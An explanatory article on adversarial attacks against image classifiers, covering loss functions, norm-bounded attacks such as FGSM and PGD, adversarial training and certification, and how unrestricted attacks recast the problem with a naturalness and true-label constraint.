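# Unrestricted adversarial attacks as an optimisation problem: maximising classifier loss under a naturalness constraint

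## Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately built or searched for so that a machine-learning model labels it wrongly while people label it correctly. Most research on adversarial examples concerns images. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) produced an image of a handwritten digit that most of five paid crowdsourcing workers read as a 0, but the classifier under attack labelled it a 7. The classifier's designers had trained it with a method that carries a mathematical guarantee against small changes to the pixels. The guarantee did not apply because a generative model had drawn the image from scratch instead of altering an existing one.

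An adversarial attack is a procedure for finding such an input, and researchers usually write it as an optimisation problem. In the common version, the attacker starts from an existing image, the reference image, and searches within a small distance of it for the input that maximises the classifier's loss. Unrestricted attacks drop the distance limit and instead require the result to look natural and keep its true label.

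### The classifier and its loss

A classifier f takes an input x and assigns it one of K labels. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale digits, x is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, and K is 10. The classifier computes one score per label. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the K probabilities are positive and add up to 1. We write p(y | x) for the probability that f gives to label y on input x. The classifier chooses the label with the highest probability.

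A classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attacked one neural network on MNIST. It mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers.

The loss L measures how badly the classifier does on a given label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, L(x, y) = −log p(y | x). With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.98 for the label y gives a loss of 0.02, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Attackers care about the predicted label, but it changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient. They use the loss as a slightly imperfect proxy because it varies smoothly. With ten labels, a loss above log 10 ≈ 2.30 on the true label means that its probability is below one tenth, so some other label must be more probable.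 Below 0.69, the true label has more than half the probability, so the classifier must predict it. Between these values, the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other nine labels.

Training and attacking use the same loss, and backpropagation computes the gradients for both. In training, the engineer keeps the images fixed, takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input image. This input gradient has one entry per pixel, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.

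Suppose an image has three pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and its input gradient is (1, 3, −2). Brightening the second pixel by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.3, and brightening the third by the same amount lowers it by about 0.2. These estimates hold only for small changes, so most attacks take many short steps and recompute the gradient after each.

### Three ways to measure a change

Norms are the usual measures of distance between two images. Suppose an attacker changes the same toy image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The difference is (0, 0.3, −0.4).

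- L0 counts the pixels that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone treats it as one.)
- L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel: 0.4.

Now consider a second attack, whose difference is (0.3, 0.3, −0.3). Its L0 is 3, its L2 is about 0.52 and its L∞ is 0.3. This change is smaller than the first by L∞ but larger by L0 and L2, so the choice of norm decides which images count as close to the reference. L∞ is popular because a low limit on it keeps every pixel close to its original value. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical case in which a network labelled a photograph "robin" with 98.23% confidence, but a change of at most 4/255 per pixel, too slight for a person to see, caused a wrong label.

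### The oracle and the attacker

Deciding that a label is wrong requires a judge who knows the right one. The literature calls this idealised human judge the oracle, o. In the notation of Song and colleagues, the classifier f labels any digital image, including static, while o labels only images that look realistic to people. Static therefore has no true label, so f cannot misclassify it. Researchers approximate the oracle with a panel of human judges. In the digit experiment, workers could click "N/A" if they saw no legitimate digit, and in a trial on ordinary MNIST images their majority votes matched the known labels 99.6% of the time.

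An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss L(x, y) for the true label y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t in advance and lowers L(x, t). Success rates from the two settings are hard to compare because, for an image of the digit 0, any of nine labels counts as success in an untargeted attack but only one does in a targeted attack.

The attacker's method for either task depends on access to the victim, the classifier under attack. With white-box access, the attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute the input gradient exactly. Other attackers can only send queries. If the victim returns its probabilities (score queries), the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel at a time slightly and recording the change in loss. Done naively, this takes 784 queries per step for an MNIST digit and about 150,000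 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph, so practical methods need to use fewer. Label-only queries are even harder to exploit, because a small change to the image usually leaves the predicted label the same and the attacker learns something only near the boundary between two labels. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) classes attacks that use such queries as decision-based.

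The remaining route needs few queries or none. The attacker computes the attack on a surrogate, a different model whose gradients are available, and hopes that it also works on the victim. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first appeared in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained surrogates on only 100 files labelled by the victim, and evaded the victim nearly as often as they did with full knowledge of it.

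Adversarial examples transfer unevenly between classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered digits to fool each of six MNIST classifiers and tested them on the other five. Error rates ranged from 2% to 87.1%, depending on the pair.

### Generative models and latent codes

Without a reference image, an attacker needs some other source of realistic pictures, and generative models supply it. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs a number that should be near 1 if the image comes from the training set and near 0 if the generator made it. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and adjusts the generator to push the discriminator's output on generated images towards 1. *NIPS 2016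 Tutorial* (2017) compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. Once training ends, the generator can work alone. Some generators also take a label as input, so that the user can ask for a 0, and Song and colleagues used one of these. (The word "adversarial" in the name refers to the contest between the two networks and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.)

A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise in many steps. Training relies on the opposite process, which mixes a clean image x₀ with Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) until hardly anything of the image remains. After t steps the mixture is xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, where ε is the noise and aₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows (*Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting*, 2026). A neural network then learns to undo the mixing. Each training round randomly picks a clean image, a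 step t and some noise, and adjusts the network so that its output for xₜ comes closer to the noise that was added (*Zero-Shot Image Restoration Using Denoising Diffusion Null-Space Model*, 2022). To generate a new image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the learned denoising step repeatedly. This typically takes dozens of passes through the network or more, whereas a GAN needs only one pass through its generator, so an attacker who wants gradients through the whole process must compute them through every pass.

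A generative model produces an image from a vector z, called the image's latent code. In a GAN, z usually has far fewer entries than the image has pixels. In a diffusion model, z is the starting noise, which has as many entries as the image or, in models that work on compressed images, as the compressed version. Small changes to z tend to alter the image in ways a person would describe in words, such as the slant of a digit or the width of a stroke. If g is the generator, then the loss L(g(z), y) is a function of z, so an attacker with white-box access can follow its gradient in latent space, much as they would follow the input gradient in pixel space.

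A photograph taken with a camera comes without a latent code. Inverting the photograph means finding a code z* for which g(z*) is as close to it as possible. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as a separate optimisation problem, which minimises a reconstruction error, such as a pixel difference, over all z. For GANs, an encoder network can estimate the code in one pass. Gradient descent on z is slower but reproduces the image more faithfully, and hybrid methods use it to refine the encoder's estimate. For diffusion models, the aim is to recover the starting noise. The reconstruction is seldom perfect, so inversion may visibly alter a photograph before the attack starts to maximise the classifier's loss.

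### From spam filters to unrestricted examples

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) traces them to 2004, when researchers showed that a limited number of careful changes to an email would get it past a linear spam filter. Biggio and colleagues extended the idea to non-linear classifiers by following gradients. Their main experiment attacked classifiers that detected malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. The attack lowered the classifier's score for "malicious" by adding up to a fixed number of keywords. Against a linear classifier, 5 to 10 modifications were almost always enough to evade detection. The attack never removed anything because that could corrupt the file, so the malicious content remained and the true label did not change.

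In the same experiments, gradient descent could move into regions that contain no real data, where the classifier's score means little. This difficulty also arises in unrestricted attacks. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term to the objective that rewards similarity to known samples of the class they wanted the classifier to output. In one test, they altered a handwritten 3 so that the classifier would label it 7. Without the term, the classifier mislabelled the image even though it only weakly resembled a 7. Adding the term produced what looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, which was more like real data but less clearly a 3.

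Szegedy and colleagues brought the problem to deep networks at the end of 2013 and coined the term "adversarial examples". They made hardly perceptible changes to photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich". On MNIST, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left a classifier with 51% accuracy. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero, which shows that the direction of a change mattered far more than its size.

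Two 2018 papers introduced the term "unrestricted adversarial examples". Song and colleagues used it for images from a generative model. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, by Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), used it for any input, including rotated images and ordinary images found by trial and error.

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest with prize money, so they had to write their definition as rules. The task is to tell birds from bicycles. An attacker with full access to the classifier may submit any image, and the attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the image unambiguously shows one of the two and the classifier labels it as the other. The classifier may abstain, but it must correctly label 80% of a private set of clean images, which prevents it from abstaining on everything. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, and the main prize goes to the first defence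 that remains unbroken for 90 days.

A norm-bounded attack places a very different demand on a defence. A designer who proves that no change smaller than some ε can alter the label has fully met that demand for the images the proof covers. Song and colleagues got most of their generated digits past classifiers with proofs of this kind, but said they had not broken the defences, because the proofs concern a different threat model (a different set of assumptions about what the attacker may do).

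An image can count as a successful attack under one statement of the unrestricted problem but not under another. If three out of five workers read a digit as a 0 and the classifier labels it a 7, the image is a success in Song and colleagues' experiment, but a unanimity rule like that of Brown and colleagues would disqualify it.

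## Maximising loss within a small distance of an image

A norm-bounded attack starts from a reference image x with true label y. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list with one number for each pixel value, and solves this problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖p ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

Here d is the number of pixel values, ‖·‖p is one of the norms described above, and ε is the attacker's budget. The second condition keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1, so the result is still a valid image. Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε is usually written as a fraction of 255. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still starts from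 the same problem, with a budget of 16/255 for attacks that must transfer to an unseen victim model.

### Three forms of the problem

The first attack on deep networks had the objective and the constraint the other way round. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest δ, measured by L2, that makes the classifier output a chosen label t. This minimum-distance form is hard to solve directly because the predicted label in the constraint changes in jumps. They therefore moved the classifier into the objective and minimised the penalised form, c‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t), where the constant c sets the weight on distance.

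Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the constant on the other term and minimised ‖δ‖₂² + c·h(x + δ), where h is a function that falls to zero when the classifier outputs t. If c is too small, the image hardly changes. If c is too large, the h term dominates and the search does little to keep δ small. In their MNIST tests, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes. They used a binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

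Under mild conditions, the norm-bounded and minimum-distance forms have the same solution if ε is well chosen. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest image on the boundary with another label. If the norm-bounded attacker has a budget of ε* and a loss that measures how far the image is from that boundary, it reaches the same image as the minimum-distance attacker. With a larger budget, it goes past the boundary to raise the loss further, so the two solutions differ. Textbook treatments often call all three forms equivalent. For example, Alam, Datta and colleagues (2022), in *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries*, state without proof that the solutions are identical if ε and the penalty constant are well chosen.

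*Non-Sparse Regularization for Multiple Kernel Learning* (2010) proves that constrained and penalised problems share solutions when the functions to be minimised are convex (bowl-shaped) and some technical conditions hold. Neural networks do not satisfy the convexity condition, and without it the two problems can have different solutions. Suppose an attacker can leave the image alone and get a loss of 0, make a change of size 1 and get 0.2, or make a change of size 2 and get 2. With a budget of 1, the norm-bounded attacker picks the change of size 1. A penalised attacker, who maximises the loss minus λ times the distance, compares 0, 0.2 − λ and 2 − 2λ. The middle option beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.2, and it beats the large change only if λ is above 1.8, so no λ ever selects it. *Necessary conditions for variational regularization schemes* (2012) gives a similar counterexample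 in one dimension. Attackers can realistically face this problem, because cross-entropy often stays almost flat while the classifier is confident and then climbs steeply.

Researchers use the norm-bounded form to test a classifier at a stated ε, and the minimum-distance form to find a separate distance for each image. Some algorithms combine the two. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) describes an attack that solves a series of norm-bounded problems, adjusting ε as it goes. Dai and colleagues keep the norm bound and add a penalty on the largest pixel change, because the bound alone doesn't favour any δ within it over another.

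### Choosing the loss

Cross-entropy is a proxy for the misclassification that the attacker wants, and a higher value does not always mean that an image is closer to being misclassified. Suppose that for one image within the budget, a three-label classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.40 and each of the others 0.30. The loss is 0.92, but the prediction is still correct. For another image within the budget, the classifier gives the true label 0.45 and one other label 0.55. The loss is only 0.80, but the prediction is wrong. An attack that maximised cross-entropy would choose the first image over the second, even though only the second is misclassified.

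Cross-entropy can also leave the attacker without a gradient to follow. If z₁, …, z_K are the classifier's scores before the softmax (its logits) and p₁, …, p_K are the probabilities, then the input gradient of the cross-entropy is

∇L = −(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

When the classifier is almost certain of the true label, p_y is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes. A computer may then round the whole gradient to exactly zero. (A targeted attack mostly avoids this at the start, since the gradient of L(x, t) is large while p_t is small.)

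A classifier can therefore look robust merely because its scores are large. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this on a published CIFAR-10 defence in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They divided its scores by 10, 100 or 1,000, which changes the probabilities but never the predicted label. With the original scores, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack had little effect. After rescaling, the defence was much less robust to the same attack.

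A margin loss avoids the softmax. It is usually written max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y, the highest score among the wrong labels minus the true label's score, and is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In the penalised form, attackers often set the loss to zero once the classifier outputs the target label. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, the search then only reduces the distance.

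Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives for targeted attacks on MNIST. With randomly chosen target labels, a margin loss on the scores succeeded every time, with an average L2 change of 3.47. The same margin computed on the probabilities succeeded only 44% of the time. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, with an average change of 4.35, about a quarter larger than the margin loss on the scores needed. Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven, which is too harsh given these figures.

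Multiplying all scores by a constant also multiplies the margin, so extreme scaling can still cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For scores of 5, 3 and 1 with the first label correct, the margin is −2 and the DLR is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 changes the margin to −2,000 but leaves the DLR at −0.5. On 43 defended models, the strongest fixed-step attack they tried left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin and 50.47% with DLR (lower is better for the attacker). On individual models, however, the margin did up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

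### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a small change, the loss is nearly linear in δ. With g for the input gradient at x,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε, whatever the other entries are, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The best δᵢ is ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if it is negative. The solution is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), which raises the linear estimate by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|), or ε‖g‖₁.

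For the earlier three-pixel gradient, (1, 3, −2), and an L∞ budget of 0.1, the best change is (0.1, 0.1, −0.1), which raises the estimated loss by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the best change points along the gradient and raises the estimate by 0.1 × √14 ≈ 0.37. In general, the estimated increase is the budget times the size of the gradient, measured in the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. The dual of L∞ is L1, and L2 is its own dual.

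Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the L∞ step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient computation per image. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier on MNIST to 99.9%. For a linear two-class model, the loss is a monotone function of a linear function of the image, so FGSM finds the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most. For a deep network, the gradient changes along the step, so a single long step can miss better perturbations.

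### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and moves the image back into the feasible set whenever a step takes it outside. The steps increase the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate. For an L∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the reference image plus random noise within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
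3. Move every pixel value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project: bring each value back to within ε of its original value, and then to between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

With a budget of 8/255 ≈ 0.031, a dark pixel with value 0.02 must stay between 0 and 0.051. Suppose the attack starts from the original value and uses a step of 2/255 ≈ 0.008. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel reaches the upper limit in four steps, and the projection cancels the fifth. If the gradient stays negative, the third step would take the pixel below 0, so the projection sets it to 0. For L2, the projection multiplies the whole of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε.

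Clipping can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Carlini and Wagner avoided clipping by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always stays in the valid range, and searching over w, which can be any number. They also rounded the result to the 256 brightness levels an image file allows. Rounding can undo a very small perturbation, so where necessary they restored the attack by changing one pixel at a time.

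The loss is not concave in δ, so PGD may stop at a local maximum far below the best one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) checked for this by restarting PGD 100,000 times from random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The maxima they found were far apart but had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. Mądry et al. conjectured that attacks that use only gradients would not find much better maxima than PGD does. Their experiments could not rule out isolated maxima that gradient methods seldom reach.

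Croce and Hein later found that PGD often overestimated a defence's robustness, even with many iterations. They blamed both the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their variant, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, halves it when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image so far. With cross-entropy, it beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 models.

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test, AutoAttack. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one with cross-entropy and the other with a targeted DLR loss that tries nine wrong labels. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for a nearby misclassified image. The fourth, Square Attack, uses up to 5,000 score queries and no gradients, so it can succeed where a defence has made gradients useless. An image counts towards a model's accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the test on more than 50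 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than 10%.

### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a barely visible perturbation can have a large effect. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a two-class model computes the score w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂, where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "cat". The attacker wants to lower the score and can change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255.

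The worst perturbation moves each pixel value by ε against the sign of its weight. Every pixel then lowers the score by 0.01 × 8/255, and the total is ε‖w‖₁ = (8/255) × 30.72 ≈ 0.96. (This assumes that no pixel value is so close to 0 or 1 that the valid range gets in the way.)

If the choice between adding and subtracting ε is random instead, the individual effects have the same size but mostly cancel, and the typical shift is ε‖w‖₂ = (8/255) × 0.01 × √3072 ≈ 0.017. Both perturbations have the same L∞ norm and the same L2 norm, but the worst one moves the score about 55 times as far. If the model converts scores to probabilities in the usual way, the worst perturbation lowers an image's probability of being a cat from 0.70 to 0.47, which changes the label. A typical random perturbation changes the probability by less than half a percentage point.

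The gap widens as the image gets larger. For n pixel values and an average weight size of m, Goodfellow and colleagues gave the worst shift as εmn, which grows with n, while the random shift grows only with √n. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph and weights of the same size, the worst shift would be about 47 and the typical random one about 0.12.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too linearly. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that, in networks made of many linear pieces, the FGSM direction crosses significantly more pieces than a random direction does. If the network were linear around the image, both directions would stay within one piece. Carlini and Wagner, however, found that the target label's score changes almost linearly between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation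 above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, because a function can change slope many times and still stay close to a straight line. The linear case explains how small changes accumulate, but it does not fully explain why networks are vulnerable.

### What the norm bound provides

The condition ‖δ‖p ≤ ε serves three purposes. The first is to keep the true label. The attack does not include an oracle check that the altered image still shows a cat, because the change is assumed to be too small to matter. For very small budgets, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a classifier should not respond to differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, since an 8-bit image file discards them.

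Larger budgets need a different argument. For ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can easily read the altered digits. This argument fails at ε = 0.5, because every possible pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. A blank grey square is then in the feasible set of every digit, and no classifier can label it correctly for all ten.

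The bound should also make the change hard to see. Mądry and colleagues said they chose the set of allowed perturbations to capture perceptual similarity, and named better notions of similarity as a direction for future research. The L∞ norm only approximates what people notice, and images within the same bound can differ visibly in quality.

The third benefit is that a simple formula gives the nearest point of an L∞ or L2 ball, so step 4 of PGD takes almost no time compared with computing the gradient. Without such a formula, the attacker would have to solve a second optimisation problem after every step.

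### Adversarial training and certificates

A defender can use the attack during training. Mądry and colleagues wrote the task as a min–max problem, where θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of allowed perturbations:

minimise over θ the average, over training images, of max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y).

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the defender solves the outer minimisation. In each training round, the defender runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. With ten PGD steps per image, this takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

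Training on perturbed images helps only if the perturbations are adversarial. In the MNIST experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left it between 86.2% and 90.4%.

If the inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image. PGD cannot establish this, because it may miss the perturbation with the highest loss. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains that a gradient search gives only a lower bound on the worst loss, and that a guarantee requires the exact value or an upper bound.

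A certificate is a proof of such a guarantee for one image, one norm and one ε. For the linear cat classifier above, the worst perturbation lowers the score by 0.96, so an image with a score of 1.2 keeps a score of at least 0.24 and its label cannot change. An image with a score of 0.8 gets no certificate.

For deep networks, calculating the worst case exactly usually takes too much computation, so researchers replace the network with a simpler convex problem whose worst case is at least as bad. If the label can't change in the simpler problem, it can't change in the network. A loose bound never certifies a vulnerable image, but it fails to certify many robust ones. According to appliedAI, linear relaxations scale well but are typically too loose. Semidefinite relaxations are tighter, but with standard solvers their running time grows with the sixth power of the number of nodes in the network,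 so doubling the nodes multiplies the time by 64.

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p > ½ under that noise, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within an L2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, this distance is about 1.16. The guarantee is probabilistic because the defender has to estimate p from samples.

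A certificate covers every attack within its budget, including attacks not yet invented. A certified label can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate. The accuracy under the worst attack lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

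Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% in 2017. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, later listed their model at 44.04%. An undefended network on the same leaderboard labelled 94.78% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. The best entry at the end of 2020 reached 65.87%, and *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% for a model from 2023.

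*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides the most recent snapshot, analysing all 98 models in this category. The most robust model correctly classifies 75.28% of images under attack and 93.6% of clean images. The attack therefore turns a correct label into a wrong one on about 18% of the test images. All 98 models date from 2018 to 2024, so the best score is at least a year and a half old.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on clean images. The best standard classifier in Bunzel's comparison labels 99.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, 5.9 percentage points more than the most robust model. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each defended model with an undefended network of the same or a similar architecture, the defended models were on average 7.59 points less accurate.

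Scores are lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the 38 defended models average 32.12% at the same budget. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, 30 models average 46.69% at 4/255.

These scores may be too high, since a stronger attack could lower any of them. *RobustBench*, the paper about the leaderboard, invites researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences, partly to discourage defences that only work against AutoAttack. The scores also depend heavily on ε. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), PGD training of a small CIFAR-10 network gave 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 22.29% at 16/255 and 11.48% at 32/255. Random guessing would give about 10%.

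## Replacing the distance limit with a naturalness requirement

An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put small marks on an existing sign. Song and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could also make a new sign, perhaps smaller or in a different font, as long as people still recognised it as a stop sign. A photo of this sign would be far from every image in the test set, so a certificate or a robust accuracy score at 8/255 does not cover it. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) gives a more practical reason for dropping the distance limit, which is that small perturbations fool classifiers less reliably as defences improve, particularly when the attack has to transfer to another model.

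### The problem as usually written

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, state the unrestricted problem in one line:

maximise L(f(x'), y) over x', subject to "x' is natural".

Here x' is the adversarial image and y is the true label of a reference image x. The problem differs from a norm-bounded attack only in its constraint. The surrounding text describes the attack as an imperceptible change to x, but x doesn't appear in the formula, and "natural" has no mathematical definition.

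Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SCA*, keep the objective but write the constraint as d(x, x') < ε, where d is a "semantic distance" between the two images. They introduce d without a formula, but presumably it should be small when two images show the same things, even if most of their pixels differ. A pencil sketch of the reference photograph might then satisfy the constraint without looking natural, while a natural photograph of an unrelated scene would violate it.

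Both algorithms handle their stated constraint indirectly, by searching over the latent codes of a diffusion model and keeping the change to the code within a fixed distance κ. Chen and colleagues also subtract from the cross-entropy a penalty of 0.1 times the mean squared pixel difference from the reference. They assume that a small enough change to the code preserves the content, and they rely on the diffusion model to keep the image natural. The attacks thus replace the distance limit in pixel space with one in latent space. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing unrestricted attacks with human judges, notes that another attack of this kind leaves the pixel changes unbounded.

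Loosening either type of constraint can only help the attacker, because every image allowed before is still allowed. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) reports that, as expected, more attacks succeeded as ε rose from 1.5 to 3. Some of the additional successes may be images that no longer show the right object, since a looser semantic constraint allows those too.

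### What the short form leaves out

Suppose that y is "cat" and that the attacker can choose among three images:

- random static, with a loss of 12.0;
- an ordinary photograph of a dog, with a loss of 9.2;
- a recoloured photograph of a cat, which the classifier takes for a dog, with a loss of 2.3.

The classifier gives "cat" a probability of about 0.000006 on the static, 0.0001 on the dog and 0.1 on the recoloured cat. Without a constraint, the attacker picks the static. If x' must be natural, the attacker picks the dog photograph, which the classifier labels correctly. The recoloured cat is the only one of the three images that fools the classifier, and the attacker picks it only if x' must also satisfy o(x') = y.

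A better classifier makes this worse. If training lowers the probability of "cat" on the dog photograph from 0.0001 to 0.000001, the loss rises from 9.2 to 13.8. Making the classifier better at recognising dogs can therefore raise the maximum of the short-form problem.

Norm-bounded attacks rarely run into this trouble because, at a small ε, no photograph of a dog lies within reach of a photograph of a cat. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three definitions of an adversarial example that agree as long as the true label stays fixed and come apart when it changes. In the notation used here, they are:

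- f(x') ≠ o(x): the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the reference image;
- f(x') ≠ o(x'): the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the altered image;
- both of these at once.

Suppose the reference x is a cat and x' is the dog photograph, which the classifier labels "dog". This label matches o(x') but differs from o(x), which is "cat", so the dog photograph counts as adversarial only because the short form compares the classifier's answer with the reference's label. The short form takes this comparison from norm-bounded attacks but drops the distance limit, which made the comparison safe by keeping x' close to x.

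A perfect classifier, with f = o everywhere, should have no adversarial examples, and it has none if we compare f(x') with o(x'). If we compare f(x') with o(x) instead, it can look very fragile, because its answer changes whenever the true label changes. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) makes a related argument about the supposed trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Near a true boundary between two classes, an accurate classifier has to change its output over a short distance. If researchers count that change as a vulnerability, accuracy and robustness seem to conflict even where they don't.

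Chen and colleagues would presumably reject the dog photograph too, since they also say in the text that the meaning of the image should stay the same. Their search is also unlikely to reach such an image, because it starts from the cat's latent code and takes only ten steps within a small distance. Smaller changes do happen. Chen and colleagues show cases in which the main subject of the picture has changed, and suggest that the automatically generated caption guiding the diffusion model may have described the original badly.

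Their success rate doesn't separate these cases from the others, because it is the percentage of images that the victim model misclassifies. The 1,000 unaltered photographs in their test already have an average "success rate" of 6.83% across ten classifiers.

An image can lose content and still keep its label. Pan and colleagues show a photograph of a woman sitting in a sled with a man standing beside her. An earlier diffusion-based attack removes the woman. If the true label is "sled", the result still satisfies o(x') = y, even though it is clearly a different picture.

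### The completed problem

Adding the label condition gives

maximise L(f(x'), y) over x', subject to x' ∈ N and o(x') = y,

where N is the set of images that look natural to people. If there is a reference image, then y = o(x), and the attacker can read it off the dataset.

The reference image matters much less in the completed problem than in a norm-bounded attack, where every x has its own feasible set. The completed problem depends on x only through its label, so all photographs of cats give the same feasible set and the same maximum. Attacks from different photographs still produce different results, because each search starts from a different image and stops early. If the attacker needs x' to be recognisable as a version of x, the problem needs another constraint, such as a limit on the semantic distance used by Pan and colleagues.

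Without a reference image, there is no dataset label to use, and the label has to come from the oracle:

maximise L(f(x'), o(x')) over x' ∈ N.

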